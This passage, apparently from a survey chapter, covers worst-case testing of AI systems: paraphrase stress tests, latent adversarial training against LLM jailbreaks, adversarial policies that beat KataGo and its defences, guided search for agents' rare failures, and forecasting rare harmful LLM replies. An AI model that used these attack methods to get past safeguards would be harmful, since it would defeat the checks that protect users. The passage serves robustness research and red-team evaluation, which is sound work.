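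Other tests found larger effects. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) compared each prompt with 26 paraphrases on 120 tasks. Changing the forms of words improved one large model's summarisation results by 23.6% and worsened those of two small models by about 16%. The worst wording therefore differs between models, so a tester has to look for it separately in each. The highest loss among the tested paraphrases is only a lower limit on the highest loss over all paraphrases.

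The last substitute is a ball of small changes to the model's internal numbers. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and its layers transform them. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them. Latent adversarial training looks for a small internal change that makes a harmful reply more likely and a harmless one less likely, then trains the model to resist it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used an l2 radius of 6.0 and 16 steps of PGD. Latent adversarial training restores the min-max objective, but many points in the ball correspond to no text, and some harmful texts may lie outside it. The worst point in the ball can therefore be worse or milder than the worst a user could cause by typing.

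### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In a board game, the rules replace the ball. An opponent may make any legal move, and nobody has to judge whether an outcome counts as a loss. Go also seems favourable for robustness, because programs learn it by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an adversary on games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

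The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits (steps of search through possible continuations) per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary defeats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99% until just before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

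KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

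| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, adversary A | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, adversary A | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, adversary B | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

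None of the defences withstood newly trained opponents, though they made attacks harder. The win rates mean little without the search budget, much as ε means little without its norm. Adversary A wins most games at 512 visits and almost none at 4,096, but a tester who stopped after that result would have missed adversary B. Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings, in shapes that people handle easily. The transformer result shows that convolution is not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that choose moves the way it does.

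Since Go has no ball, Tseng and colleagues propose three other standards for robustness. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. Training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation. The program should also be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. The second standard measures the computation an attacker needs instead of the size of the change to the input, so it also applies to systems with no natural measure of distance.

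Results from other games agree with those from Go. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training agents against one another generally made them harder to exploit, but a trained exploiter eventually won more than half of its games against every agent. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-playing agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although each result comes from a single run. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared targeted with random removal of a poker agent's options. The targeted adversary's advantage over random removal again grew with the size of the problem, from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

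In cooperative games, letting the partner make any legal move is too permissive, because the worst possible partner sabotages the game. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), every agent scored zero with such a partner, so we learn nothing about the agents from those scores. Ruling out sabotage, which serves the same purpose as a small ε for images, let the search find real weaknesses, such as an agent that relies on its partner always moving around it clockwise.

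### Finding an agent's rare failures

If a tester cares about accidents rather than opponents, the set to search is every starting situation that the agent could ordinarily meet. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studies two simulated agents. One drives a car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. The other tries to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting posture and fails if it falls over.

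Random testing runs the agent from randomly drawn situations until it fails. The typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 attempts, after training on about 300,000 attempts. Testing it for as many attempts as it trained on would still leave more than a 5% chance of seeing no failure.

A failure is also a yes-or-no event, so the tester has no loss to climb. Uesato and colleagues got around this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent:

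1. During training, record each starting situation, how far the agent had got in its training, and whether it failed. Early versions fail often.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given situation.
3. Draw many ordinary situations, and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat step 3 with new draws until the agent fails.

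They tested five agents of each kind. The table gives the medians:

| Agent | Attempts to find a failure, random testing | Attempts to find a failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Because the search uses only situations that occur in ordinary operation, it can also estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary operation. The tester keeps each drawn situation with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, then weights each failure by the inverse of the probability of keeping it. For example, the tester keeps 10% of situations with a predicted failure probability of 1%, and 1% of situations with a predicted failure probability of 0.01%, so a failure in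 the second group counts ten times as much. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000.

A poor predictor makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as no prediction is zero. The larger risk is that the finished agent fails in ways its earlier versions never did. The search would then cover the wrong situations, and a small number of attempts would probably underestimate the failure rate.

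### Being right every time

Language models can also have rare failures on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google researchers built to measure these failures. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. The right answer may differ within a family.

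Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
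| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average for these five, the best of the 18, is 86%. The stricter score requires all 16 answers to be right, so it tests the worst of the 16. It replaces the ball with four neighbouring questions and the search with repeated sampling. Like robust accuracy, it can fall but not rise as the tester adds question variants or samples more answers.

If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer all 16 questions correctly only about 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Models also share weak points. In one family of four spatial reasoning variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78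 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model from a small panel had already answered wrongly, so the test is not a random sample of everyday questions. The panel included none of the five models in the table. The test is not a full worst-case search either, because nobody looked for the variant that would be hardest for each model. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but they answered each one only once and never saw the variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

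### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Sixteen tries are very few for a model that answers billions of requests a day. A company may test a thousand queries before release and see no failure, then see one in the next hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts such failures from the small sample.

A language model's replies vary, so each query has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if no test reply shows it. Testers can estimate p by sampling many replies, or calculate the probability of one specific reply directly. The quantity to forecast is the highest p among n queries, a worst case over a sample instead of a ball. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

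**score = −log(−log p)**

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest score rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 6.1 for 10,000 queries, or a p of about one in 460, and 4.1 for 100,000 queries, or about one in 60, although no query in the test came close to that. Small probabilities also add up. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing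 at least one failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models the figure was 72%, and some of the misses were large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the forecast, a company whose test found no failures would have no estimate of the worst query.

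The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary users whose habits change slowly. It also held for the simulated misuse in these tests, because another model wrote all the requests in advance and never adjusted them to the replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same assumption when it forecasts the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a chosen level of risk.

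The straight line describes how bad the worst query becomes as users draw more queries at random. It does not hold for an attacker who learns from each reply, because such an attacker can go directly to a query that random drawing would not reach in billions of attempts. KataGo's weakness, for example, had apparently gone unexploited through years of public Go play until someone trained an opponent to find it. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can also overstate the risk, by finding failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use.
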